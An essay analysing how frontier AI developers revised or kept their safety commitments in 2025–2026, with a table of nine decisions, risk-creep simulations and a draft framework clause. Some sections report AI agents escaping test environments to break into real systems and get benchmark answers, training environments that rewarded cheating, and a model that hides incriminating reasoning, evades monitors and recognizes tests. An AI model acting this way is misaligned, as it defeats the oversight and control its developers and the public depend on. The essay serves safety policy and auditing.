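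Anthropic lowered the bar for stronger protections it would have needed later, but not for those already in place. It also loosened the AI research threshold, so a model now has to do much more before it triggers anything. Removing the lower threshold ended the duty to make an affirmative case, though Risk Reports may cover some of the same points.

Better measurement or safeguards cannot explain why Anthropic dropped the pause, because it reported that measurement had turned out worse than it had hoped and that the safeguards might be unachievable. An unachievable safeguard is a reason to abandon a promise to wait for it only if waiting does too much harm. Rivals account for much of that harm, but not all, because a company with no competitors would also lose revenue during a pause. The case for an explanation other than rivals is stronger for the AI research threshold, where Anthropic had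 a real problem with measurement, though it is unclear whether the new threshold solved it.

Anthropic has not restored the implied promise, but it has acted more cautiously than the policy requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, calls such steps voluntary and unilateral. It also says that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". But the essay is not part of the policy, and a company can end a voluntary step whenever it likes.

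The rule may change soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing proposals on the pace of AI development. But these are public policy proposals, so even ambitious ones would not by themselves restore a commitment that binds Anthropic.

By these tests, Anthropic dropped the pause because of what it expected rivals to do, not because a rival had crossed a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned in 2024 of companies that relax because they assume others will. With the AI research threshold, Anthropic seems instead to have adjusted the line as it got close. That may be just as worrying, but it needs a different remedy, such as having an outsider judge when a model has crossed the line.

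### Whether other developers followed

One company's change can start a ratchet only if it gives the next company a reason to change. Williams and Freund feared that Anthropic's rewrite would do this, because many companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They were especially worried that others might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their promises to hold back a model, without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

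The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published in April and May show no general retreat, though for Meta this is based on the company's own description. It is unclear whether Anthropic's rewrite influenced any of them. Google DeepMind and Meta published theirs within about two months of the rewrite and had probably started work before it, so their frameworks are poor evidence either way.

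In its older framework, which it was still applying in September, OpenAI promises to halt development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped a promise much like this one. Under section 4.3, OpenAI can loosen its promise because of a rival's conduct, so the framework resembles Anthropic's old arrangement of starting with a high bar and lowering it later. At least until the autumn, OpenAI had not followed Anthropic in reversing that default.

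Better evidence of Anthropic's influence will come from OpenAI's planned rewrite of that framework. An auditor should check whether the rewrite keeps the promise to halt, and whether it moves any of OpenAI's own requirements into a list of recommendations for the industry. If it does, the auditor should look for mentions of Anthropic in the footnotes, the announcement and the board papers. OpenAI has credited Anthropic in footnotes before, so a public acknowledgment is possible. Without one, similar wording would be weak evidence of imitation, because both companies face the same rivals and the same difficult tests. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI adopted the looser commitments but not the Risk Reports, the board's approval or the promise to match a competitor's better safeguards.

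## What developers did after a rival crossed a line

A developer can change its conduct without changing its framework, by skipping a test that the framework requires or taking a precaution that it doesn't. Judging whether developers have followed rivals in lowering their standards therefore requires a record of what they did with particular models, especially after a rival had crossed a danger threshold.

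A developer can strengthen its safeguards without raising its bar. When Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 more strictly than its earlier models, it was applying a rule it already had. In the table below, a bar *held* if the developer applied its existing requirement, *rose* if the developer began to require something new, and *fell* if the developer went ahead with less than its rules had required or rewrote them to require less.

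### Nine decisions in 2025 and 2026

| When | What had happened before | What the developer did | Did it cite a rival? | Its bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter biological safeguards | OpenAI strengthened its own and applied them to GPT-5-Thinking | Not in its later account | Held |
| February 2026 | xAI had released a model that exceeded xAI's own limit on lying | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics say its framework required | No | Fell, if the critics are right |
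| February 2026 | The same release by xAI | Google released a much stronger version of Gemini 3 Deep Think and pointed to an earlier model's risk tests | No | Fell, if the critics are right |
| February 2026 | No crossing that Anthropic named | Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause | Yes, rivals in general | Fell for future models |
| June 2026 | Anthropic itself had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April | Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with filters | Not known | Unclear |
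| By July 2026 | The US government had restricted Anthropic's newest models | OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers | No, but officials compared the models | Rose, because officials intervened |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Anthropic checked its own tests, paused some training and set new rules for testers | Yes | Rose |
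| August–September 2026 | Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents | OpenAI slowed the training of GPT-6 Astra, then released it with stronger safeguards | No | Rose for training, held for release |
| November 2026 | OpenAI had released Astra, its first model rated Critical | Anthropic delayed training its next model and paused general releases | No | Rose |

Anthropic cited rivals in two of these nine decisions. In February it weakened a promise because of what competitors would probably do, and in July it tightened its testing because of something a competitor had disclosed. No developer cited a particular rival's crossing as its reason for lowering its bar in any of the nine.

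### Biology in 2025, and xAI's limit on lying

OpenAI's biological safeguards came soon after Anthropic's. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The next month, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI set out how it would strengthen its protections, expand testing and work with outside experts, because its models were approaching its High threshold for biology.

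Neither company relaxed its safeguards because the other had a dangerous model. But this is a poor test of whether one developer's crossing lowers the bar for the next. OpenAI's section 4.3 applies only if the rival lacks comparable safeguards, and Anthropic had just strengthened its own. The two companies' models also reached similar capability levels at about the same time, and the companies had similar rules for what to do next, so OpenAI would probably have acted without Anthropic's example.

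xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, behaved differently. Its first full framework, of August 2025, barred it from releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a greater danger with such a model, because people use it to carry out tasks. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, one point inside the limit.

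In this case, xAI clearly went ahead with less than its own rules required. But the limit concerned lying, whereas OpenAI's thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. xAI's release would not have triggered OpenAI's clause, and OpenAI did not mention the release when it made its own disputed decision six months later.

### Three loosenings in one month

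OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. Critics argue that, under the company's framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment (the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions). Gallagher points out that in the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI described the safeguards as being activated, but on page 29 it conceded that they might not appear to meet the required standard.

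OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI had no robust way to test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution with GPT-5-Thinking, but let it count in favor of release with GPT-5.3-Codex. It added safeguards to the first model because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, yet left safeguards out of the second although it could not reliably measure the ability that determined whether they were needed.

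Google followed on February 12 with an updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons at greater length. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said those done for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said Google had also run further safety tests. A week after the release, Google published a separate safety document for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

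Anthropic's rewrite took effect on February 24, so three leading developers loosened their standards, or arguably did, within one month. The timing alone doesn't show that one company's lapse led to the next, and the three explanations have little in common. OpenAI's was about the meaning of a sentence, Google's was about which model it had tested, and only Anthropic's was about competition. None of the companies pointed to the other two, and Anthropic had been preparing its rewrite for much longer than a few weeks. All three were under pressure from the same race, which can lead several developers to lower their standards at once without any of them following another.

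### When the comparison made the rules stricter

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company gave access only to selected organizations, so they could secure their own software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

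Within about two months, Anthropic went from withholding this level of ability to selling it with filters. Whether that lowered the bar depends on how much protection the filters gave compared with keeping most people out. Anthropic still gave Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, only to chosen partners.

The US government then made the decision for the companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials next concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and made OpenAI delay the full release and divide the model into restricted tiers.

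Under most competitor-relative clauses, finding that a model is no more capable than a rival's is a reason to relax restrictions. The officials made the same kind of finding but used it to extend a restriction from one company to another. They could do this because the earlier model was already restricted and because they lost no sales by being strict. But the system was not very dependable. Nolan describes an administration that was holding back some models and releasing others with few rules and little transparency.

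### The summer of incidents

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic responded by reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and on July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computers.

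Anthropic's response to a disclosure by OpenAI is the clearest case in the record of one developer changing its conduct because of another. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) credits the disclosure with prompting the investigation. Anthropic found that it had relied on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment, and that a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open. It paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards by trial and error.

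Anthropic then asked outside testers to accept new rules. Under these rules, tests should normally run without internet access, and the model should try to escape from the environment, under close supervision, before the real test begins. Prompts should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming it has no access. In the July incidents, Claude had been told it had no access, and it may have concluded that the real systems it reached were part of a simulation.

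OpenAI's own response was larger. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On August 18 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, which Fortune (2026) called the first time the company had paused development for safety reasons. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

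OpenAI's framework includes a promise of a halt for Critical models, but some work on Astra continued because it already met the new requirements. That seems consistent with the promise, since the company had by then specified the safeguards, but a reader of the framework might have expected all work to stop.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. However, each request that gets through could be more dangerous because Astra is better at hacking. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time when its safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

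According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It is less likely to write down incriminating thoughts in the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and when testers instructed it to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it broke safety restrictions less often. That may be a sound judgment, but an auditor should ask how much harder to monitor Astra would have had to be for OpenAI not to release it, and whether anybody had written down that limit beforehand.

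### What employees said about the pressure

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. Mowshowitz reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

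The signatories wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They are in a position to know, so their account is better evidence of the pressure than any model of a race. The claim is also convenient for their employers, because it makes the government responsible for the next step. The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

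Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by a single developer would only change who was in the lead, according to Quartz (2026). It added that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly kept training during a pause might take the lead.

Yet by the end of August both companies had paused part of their training without any agreement between them. The pauses were short, and both companies resumed most of the work under new controls. The pauses show that a leading developer can tolerate a few weeks' delay, despite what the statement might suggest, but nobody has tried a unilateral pause of six months. Adler told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the pauses were a good start but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

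### No announced use of a competitor-relative clause

None of OpenAI's announcements about Astra in August and September mentions section 4.3 or cites a rival's weak safeguards to justify a decision. Gallagher's survey of commitments that companies evaded, ignored or rewrote includes no case of a company formally invoking a competitor-relative clause.

This absence means more for some clauses than for others. OpenAI's section 4.3 requires public acknowledgment, so using it silently would break that condition, and Anthropic would now have to describe such a comparison in a Risk Report. But OpenAI's section 4.2 and the other companies' clauses require no announcement, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's model had influenced a decision.

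### Pressure without a formal decision

If competition shortens testing, the framework can offer less protection without changing. Outsiders can measure the time between a warning and a release. 27 days before releasing Astra, OpenAI first announced that the model might be Critical, and it confirmed the rating only two days before release. Company staff had been testing throughout, and OpenAI had said it would involve government agencies and selected safety organizations. But anyone who learned of the confirmed rating from the public announcement had two days to object.

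A single interval can't show a trend. An auditor would need the same dates for each of a developer's major models, and would have to allow for more capable models taking longer to test. If a developer took 60 days over one model, 40 over the next and 27 over the one after that, while the list of dangers grew, it would need to explain why the intervals had shortened.

Anthropic's August post contains better evidence of haste. By the spring of 2026, the company was making training environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which its models learn, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged environments that rewarded cheating, and new problems appeared faster than people could fix them. Some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use.

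This could happen without anyone at Anthropic deciding to lower a standard, and without a rival crossing a line. It resembles the way NASA's reviewers got used to burned seals, except that in April Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use. It readmitted the flagged environments only after repairs. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws contributed to the July incidents, and it later acknowledged that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment that severe.

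Outside testers offer limited protection against such problems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes models that recognize when they are being tested, which makes it hard to predict how they will behave elsewhere. Testers also depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

### Grading the text and grading the conduct

Independent reviewers can compare frameworks over time, but a better document doesn't guarantee better behavior. xAI's draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, so any reviewer would have graded the August version higher. A week after the August version came out, xAI exceeded the one clear limit in it. Google DeepMind's framework also improved between its second and third versions and, according to an outside review, again in April 2026. The dispute over Deep Think came between those two improvements.

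The Midas Project comes closer to grading conduct, because it tracks apparent violations of safety policies as well as changes to them. Readers can use its list to learn what went wrong, but not whether developers keep their promises more or less often than before, because the project looks for failures. Measuring that would require checking the same commitments at every release, including those where nothing went wrong.

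The Midas Project also noticed that shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it. This Frontier Compliance Framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed commitments remain in its voluntary policy. OpenAI published a separate compliance document a few months later. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, but the law gave both companies the same reason to keep their detailed promises out of the legally binding text.

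### Amodei's "race to the top"

Anthropic's chief executive believes that competition can also pull standards up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the company's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". The essay also called for a slower pace of improvement and for coordination among companies and governments. The sequel of November 30 explains how this "race to the top" is supposed to work:

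1. A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it.
2. Some skilled candidates choose that company because of the practice.
3. They tell the companies they turned down why they did so.
4. Those companies take more interest in the practice.

Amodei asks new employees to carry out the third step, and writes that a few such messages almost always have an effect. He adds that customers and the press sometimes create similar pressure. The essay gives no count of practices that spread this way, but the mechanism has some outside support. OpenAI had recently lost several safety leaders when it paused its training. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without the pause.

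If the race to the top were strong, good practices should spread between companies without an accident or an official order. The table has little evidence of that. Officials imposed the restrictions on GPT-5.6. Anthropic's new testing rules did follow an example of openness by its rival OpenAI, but OpenAI was disclosing a serious failure. OpenAI slowed down after the same failure and a warning about its own model.

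Nolan's September article gives a less flattering account of the same competition, in which the two companies seemed to be trying to show who took safety more seriously without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public. This kind of competition encourages precautions that are easy to announce, but not expensive ones.

The best candidate for a real success of the race to the top is Anthropic's September commitment to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as the evaluators now inside the company. According to Amodei, a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind grant the same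 access before any law requires it, that will be a clear example of the race to the top working.

Critics object to the strategy even if it works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company that races ahead to set an example also induces its rivals to race, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low to justify doing so. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei was winning the race he proposed to slow.

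Other developers have not clearly followed Anthropic since it loosened its rules in February, which is good news for anyone worried that one developer's retreat will lead to another's. But if Anthropic has so little influence on them when it loosens its rules, it may not have much more when it tightens them.

### How much the November delay changes

Anthropic's latest decision did not fit the ratchet pattern. Soon after a rival released a model rated Critical, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained a more powerful model. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to this work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining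 to January*.

Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, and had limited one model's use inside the company. These decisions set a stricter standard that outsiders could later check, since Anthropic can't easily resume releases without showing that its filters have improved.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues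 during the delay.

Another of Anthropic's measures has a larger effect in the same model. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. If it kept doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

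The two judgments of the six weeks can both be right. A delay can be expensive for a company that might lose customers to a rival and still have almost no effect on when dangerous abilities arrive. Even though progress hardly slowed, the delay will have been worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the next model much harder to steal.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether outsiders could tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the following weeks refining them. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The evaluators inside the company could settle the question by checking the schedule from before the decision.

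ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that markets force developers to hide their caution.

### How far to trust nine decisions

Most of the verdicts that a bar rose rest on what the developer reported about itself, while two of the three verdicts that a bar fell rest on the work of a watchdog that looks for violations. The developers and the watchdog each had reasons to publish what they did, so the table would be missing any lapse that neither noticed or wanted to mention.

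An accurate announcement can still mislead for a while. On August 14, Anthropic stated that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Four days later OpenAI disclosed a pause, and anyone comparing the two companies at that point would have concluded that only OpenAI had paused. On August 31, Anthropic revealed that it had paused higher-risk training for several weeks after the July incidents, so its pause was probably already under way when it made the August 14 statement.

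Nine decisions is also a small sample. Even if each had been a fair test of whether a developer would lower its bar because of a rival's crossing, finding no such case would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 28% per decision. A chance of 1 in 5 would still fit the record, and over many releases it would be enough to drive a ratchet. The calculation also overstates the evidence, because it treats the nine decisions as independent when Anthropic and OpenAI made eight of them.

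The bigger problem is that few of the nine cases were fair tests, because in most of them the rival had strong safeguards or had just strengthened them. Developers that matched a careful rival's safeguards in 2025 and 2026 might still relax their own in response to a careless one.

Open-weight models could soon provide that test. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, many of which let anyone download their models. If that gap holds, a Chinese developer could match Astra's hacking ability by about September 2027. Once it published the model's files, users could remove the safeguards. OpenAI would then have its strongest reason yet to use the clause, if its rewritten framework still contained it.

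## Writing a rule that heeds rivals and still binds

A developer that rewrites its framework can allow some response to a rival's careless release and still limit how far that response may go. The wording matters because clauses that look equally cautious can lead to very different levels of risk after a few rounds of competition.

### Ten rounds under four rules

Suppose six developers each sell a model with a residual risk of 1. Residual risk is what Ziosi and colleagues call the risk that remains after safeguards. In each round, every developer looks at the other five's risk levels from the previous round and moves its own, up or down, to exactly the level its rule gives. Nobody breaks a rule, and nobody gets better at making safeguards.

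| Rule | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% more risk than the laxest rival | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 10% stricter than the laxest rival, with exact knowledge | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| The same, but judging each rival with a 15% error | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| Up to 10% more than the laxest rival, but never over 10% above the starting level | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

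The first rule multiplies risk by 1.1 each time it is applied, so ten applications raise risk to about 2.59 times its original level. This is the simplest form of what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep."

Under the second rule, risk falls by 10% a round if all six developers follow it exactly. A real developer is unlikely to tighten its safeguards because of a clause that permits it to loosen them, so the more useful result is that no developer ends up taking more risk than its laxest rival. This limit does little if one reckless rival raises its risk to 10, because the others may then raise theirs to 9.

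The third rule has the same wording as the second, but the developers no longer know exactly how safe their rivals are. The calculation has four steps:

1. All five rivals have a true risk of 1. A developer's estimate of each is too high or too low by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 15%. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution.
2. Typical estimates for the five are then 0.83, 0.93, 1.00, 1.07 and 1.17. They are right on average, but the rule uses only the highest. The highest of five such errors is on average 1.163 standard deviations above zero, so the laxest-looking rival appears to be at 1 + 1.163 × 0.15 = 1.174.
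3. The developer stays 10% stricter than that, at 0.9 × 1.174 = 1.057.
4. All six do the same, so risk grows by 5.7% a round. After ten rounds it is 1.057 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 1.74.

Every developer can honestly report that it was stricter than its laxest rival appeared to be, but the apparent laxity it was responding to was partly due to measurement error. All six developers are equally dangerous, and 74% more dangerous than when they started.

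The calculation applies the average result of each round to all six developers, so they stay equally strict. If their separate mistakes drove them apart, risk would grow faster, because the rival that looked laxest would often really be laxer. Risk would also grow faster if developers used high estimates to loosen their safeguards but ignored low ones. It would then grow at about 7% a round, roughly doubling in ten rounds.

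Adding rivals makes the problem worse, because the most extreme error is larger when there are more of them. With ten rivals instead of five, risk reaches 2.8, more than under the openly permissive first rule. With only two, it falls slightly. With five, the error must stay below about 9.5% to keep risk from growing. Even 15% may be optimistic, given how little developers can learn about one another's safeguards. Williams and colleagues add that a company may be biased toward overrating its own safeguards and underrating its competitors'.

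A rule can correct for this by making the developer count a rival as lax only when the evidence is strong. For example, it could subtract two standard deviations from every estimate. The rival that looks laxest would then count as 0.87 instead of 1.17, and ordinary estimation errors would no longer justify lowering the bar.

Another option is to compare with the middle rival instead of the laxest. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might promise standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to check. The effect depends on how that baseline is defined. If it is the laxest-looking of five rivals, the same 15% errors raise risk to about 5 after ten rounds. If it is the average, random errors mostly cancel, but one rival at 10 and four at 1 give an average of 2.8, while the median stays at 1. The median fails when most rivals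 loosen together, and there would then be no outlier to make the change noticeable.

The fourth rule stops at 1.1 even if a rival goes to 10. Measurement errors also do less damage under this rule, because each round's comparison starts from the same fixed point. If a developer misjudges its own model by 15%, that error doesn't carry over into the next round's limit.

### A draft clause

The following clause combines a fixed limit with some freedom to respond to rivals. Its numbers are only examples.

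1. The developer measures the risk that remains after safeguards against a world with no AI models newer than 2023.
2. Whatever rivals do, the developer keeps its misuse filters, and this risk never rises more than 10% in total above the original limit.
3. Within that allowance, the developer may relax a safeguard if outside testers confirm that a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker protection. A model that a rival released under a clause like this one doesn't count.
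4. The relaxation ends after six months, or 30 days after the rival repairs or withdraws its model if that comes first.
5. The developer publishes the relaxation, its reasons and the test results 30 days before the relaxation takes effect.
6. Directors with no responsibility for products or sales must approve it in a recorded vote.
7. If a rival has a clearly better safeguard, the developer adopts it within six months or publishes its reasons for not doing so.

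All seven parts can fail without anybody openly breaking them, so an auditor needs to know what each failure looks like.

### Which year, and which tools

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (also known as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*) warns that when risk is measured against a baseline that includes the latest models, each new model may look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Its first recommendation is that developers state which baseline they use.

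Anthropic's comparison with the best AI of 2023 appears only in a footnote to its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The footnote begins with "e.g.", so the year is only an example. The threshold for known weapons no longer specifies a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) records that Anthropic previously compared what attackers with funding and up to a year could do using the model with what they could do using "2023-level online resources".

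OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses a criterion called "net new" to decide which dangers to track. The outcome must be impossible to bring about "with existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" and without frontier AI. A rival's model therefore can't remove a danger from the list by making it commonplace. The biological weapons threshold also uses 2021, but without the "e.g.", and the thresholds for AI that improves itself compare progress with 2024.

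The cybersecurity thresholds give no baseline date. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale hacking, so once a rival's model had removed them, someone could argue that none were left. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares against a world "without generative AI". That works as a fixed baseline even though it names no year.

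These OpenAI dates are in the text the company plans to rewrite. Readers of the new version should check whether it keeps the years and whether it adds one for cybersecurity.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks a fixed year prevents a "shifting goalpost" but may prove too inflexible in the long term. If DNA suppliers started screening every order, or a country stockpiled a good vaccine, a comparison with 2021 could exaggerate a model's danger. A developer can deal with this by freezing only the AI in its baseline. It would compare novices who have the new model with novices who don't. Both groups would face today's DNA screening, and neither would use any other AI newer than 2023.

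That comparison gets harder to run every year, because fewer people work without AI and search engines now include it. Take the earlier example of a model that raises novices' success rate from 5% to 33%, a gain of 28 percentage points. If half of the comparison group secretly use an equally good model, that group's rate rises to 19%, and the new model seems to add only 14 points. This error can be mistaken for good news, because the measured danger shrinks from one test to the next. The first thing to check is how the researchers kept AI away from the comparison group, and whether that group is doing better than similar groups did a few years ago.

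### Floors under safeguards and caps on risk

A framework can set a floor as a list of safeguards the developer must keep, or as a cap on the remaining risk. The draft clause includes both because they fail in different ways.

Anthropic's promise to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections is a floor of the first kind. It requires filters at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers. Rivals' actions can't change that standard, and anyone at the company can check that the filters are still running.

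A filter can become less effective without anybody weakening it, because attackers learn. One that missed 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests when it was new might miss 40 two years later, and each miss could do more harm if the model behind it had become more capable. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't give guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". When a filter declines this way, the list of safeguards stays the same from report to report while test attacks succeed more often.

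A floor also protects only against the dangers it covers. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's May 2025 policy described a possible cyber threshold but postponed defining it, and that version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability and has restricted models because of it, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold that would require this. An auditor should therefore compare the dangers listed in a framework with those in the developer's own safety reports.

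A cap on risk doesn't depend on particular tools, but a cap stated as a percentage needs a baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Capping the increase at 10% would allow about $50 billion in additional damage with the first figure as the baseline and about $1.7 billion with the second. A cap in dollars or lives needs no baseline, though the developer still has to estimate the harm.

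The cap must also limit the total change since the beginning, not the change since the last revision. If a developer resets its starting point every round, a 10% cap allows another 10% each time, and after ten rounds risk is back at 2.59. A reset can look like routine maintenance, such as replacing "2023" with "2026" in a new version to keep the comparison up to date. The remedy is to keep the old measurement in every report next to any new one.

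Repeated testing can also weaken a cap. If a developer tests its model five times, each with a 15% error, and reports only the lowest result, a model with a true risk of 1.33 will typically appear to be at 1.1. A sign of this is a report that lists one test when the logs contain five.

Finally, a cap on each developer doesn't limit the total risk. For accidents, where every model adds its own risk, six developers at 1.1 produce a total of 6.6, and twelve produce 13.2. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A single developer can't do that for the others, but it can decide in advance what it will do itself, such as restrict a model to vetted customers once outside testers judge the total too high.

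### Making a relaxation end

With an expiry date, people who want to keep a safeguard weak have to produce new evidence every six months, instead of leaving those who want it restored to reopen a settled decision.

The date has no effect if the developer can renew the relaxation by pointing to rivals who loosened their own rules in response. The draft clause prevents this by not counting models that rivals released under similar clauses. This exclusion depends on rivals being honest about why they made a change. A rival that relaxed its filters because of a competitor might describe the change as an improvement in efficiency, and its model would then count. Testers can ask for the date and reason for each change, but they may not get a truthful answer.

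If the rival's model is open-weight, the reason for a relaxation will still exist after six months or six years. Renewal may then be justified each time, leaving the cap to limit the damage.

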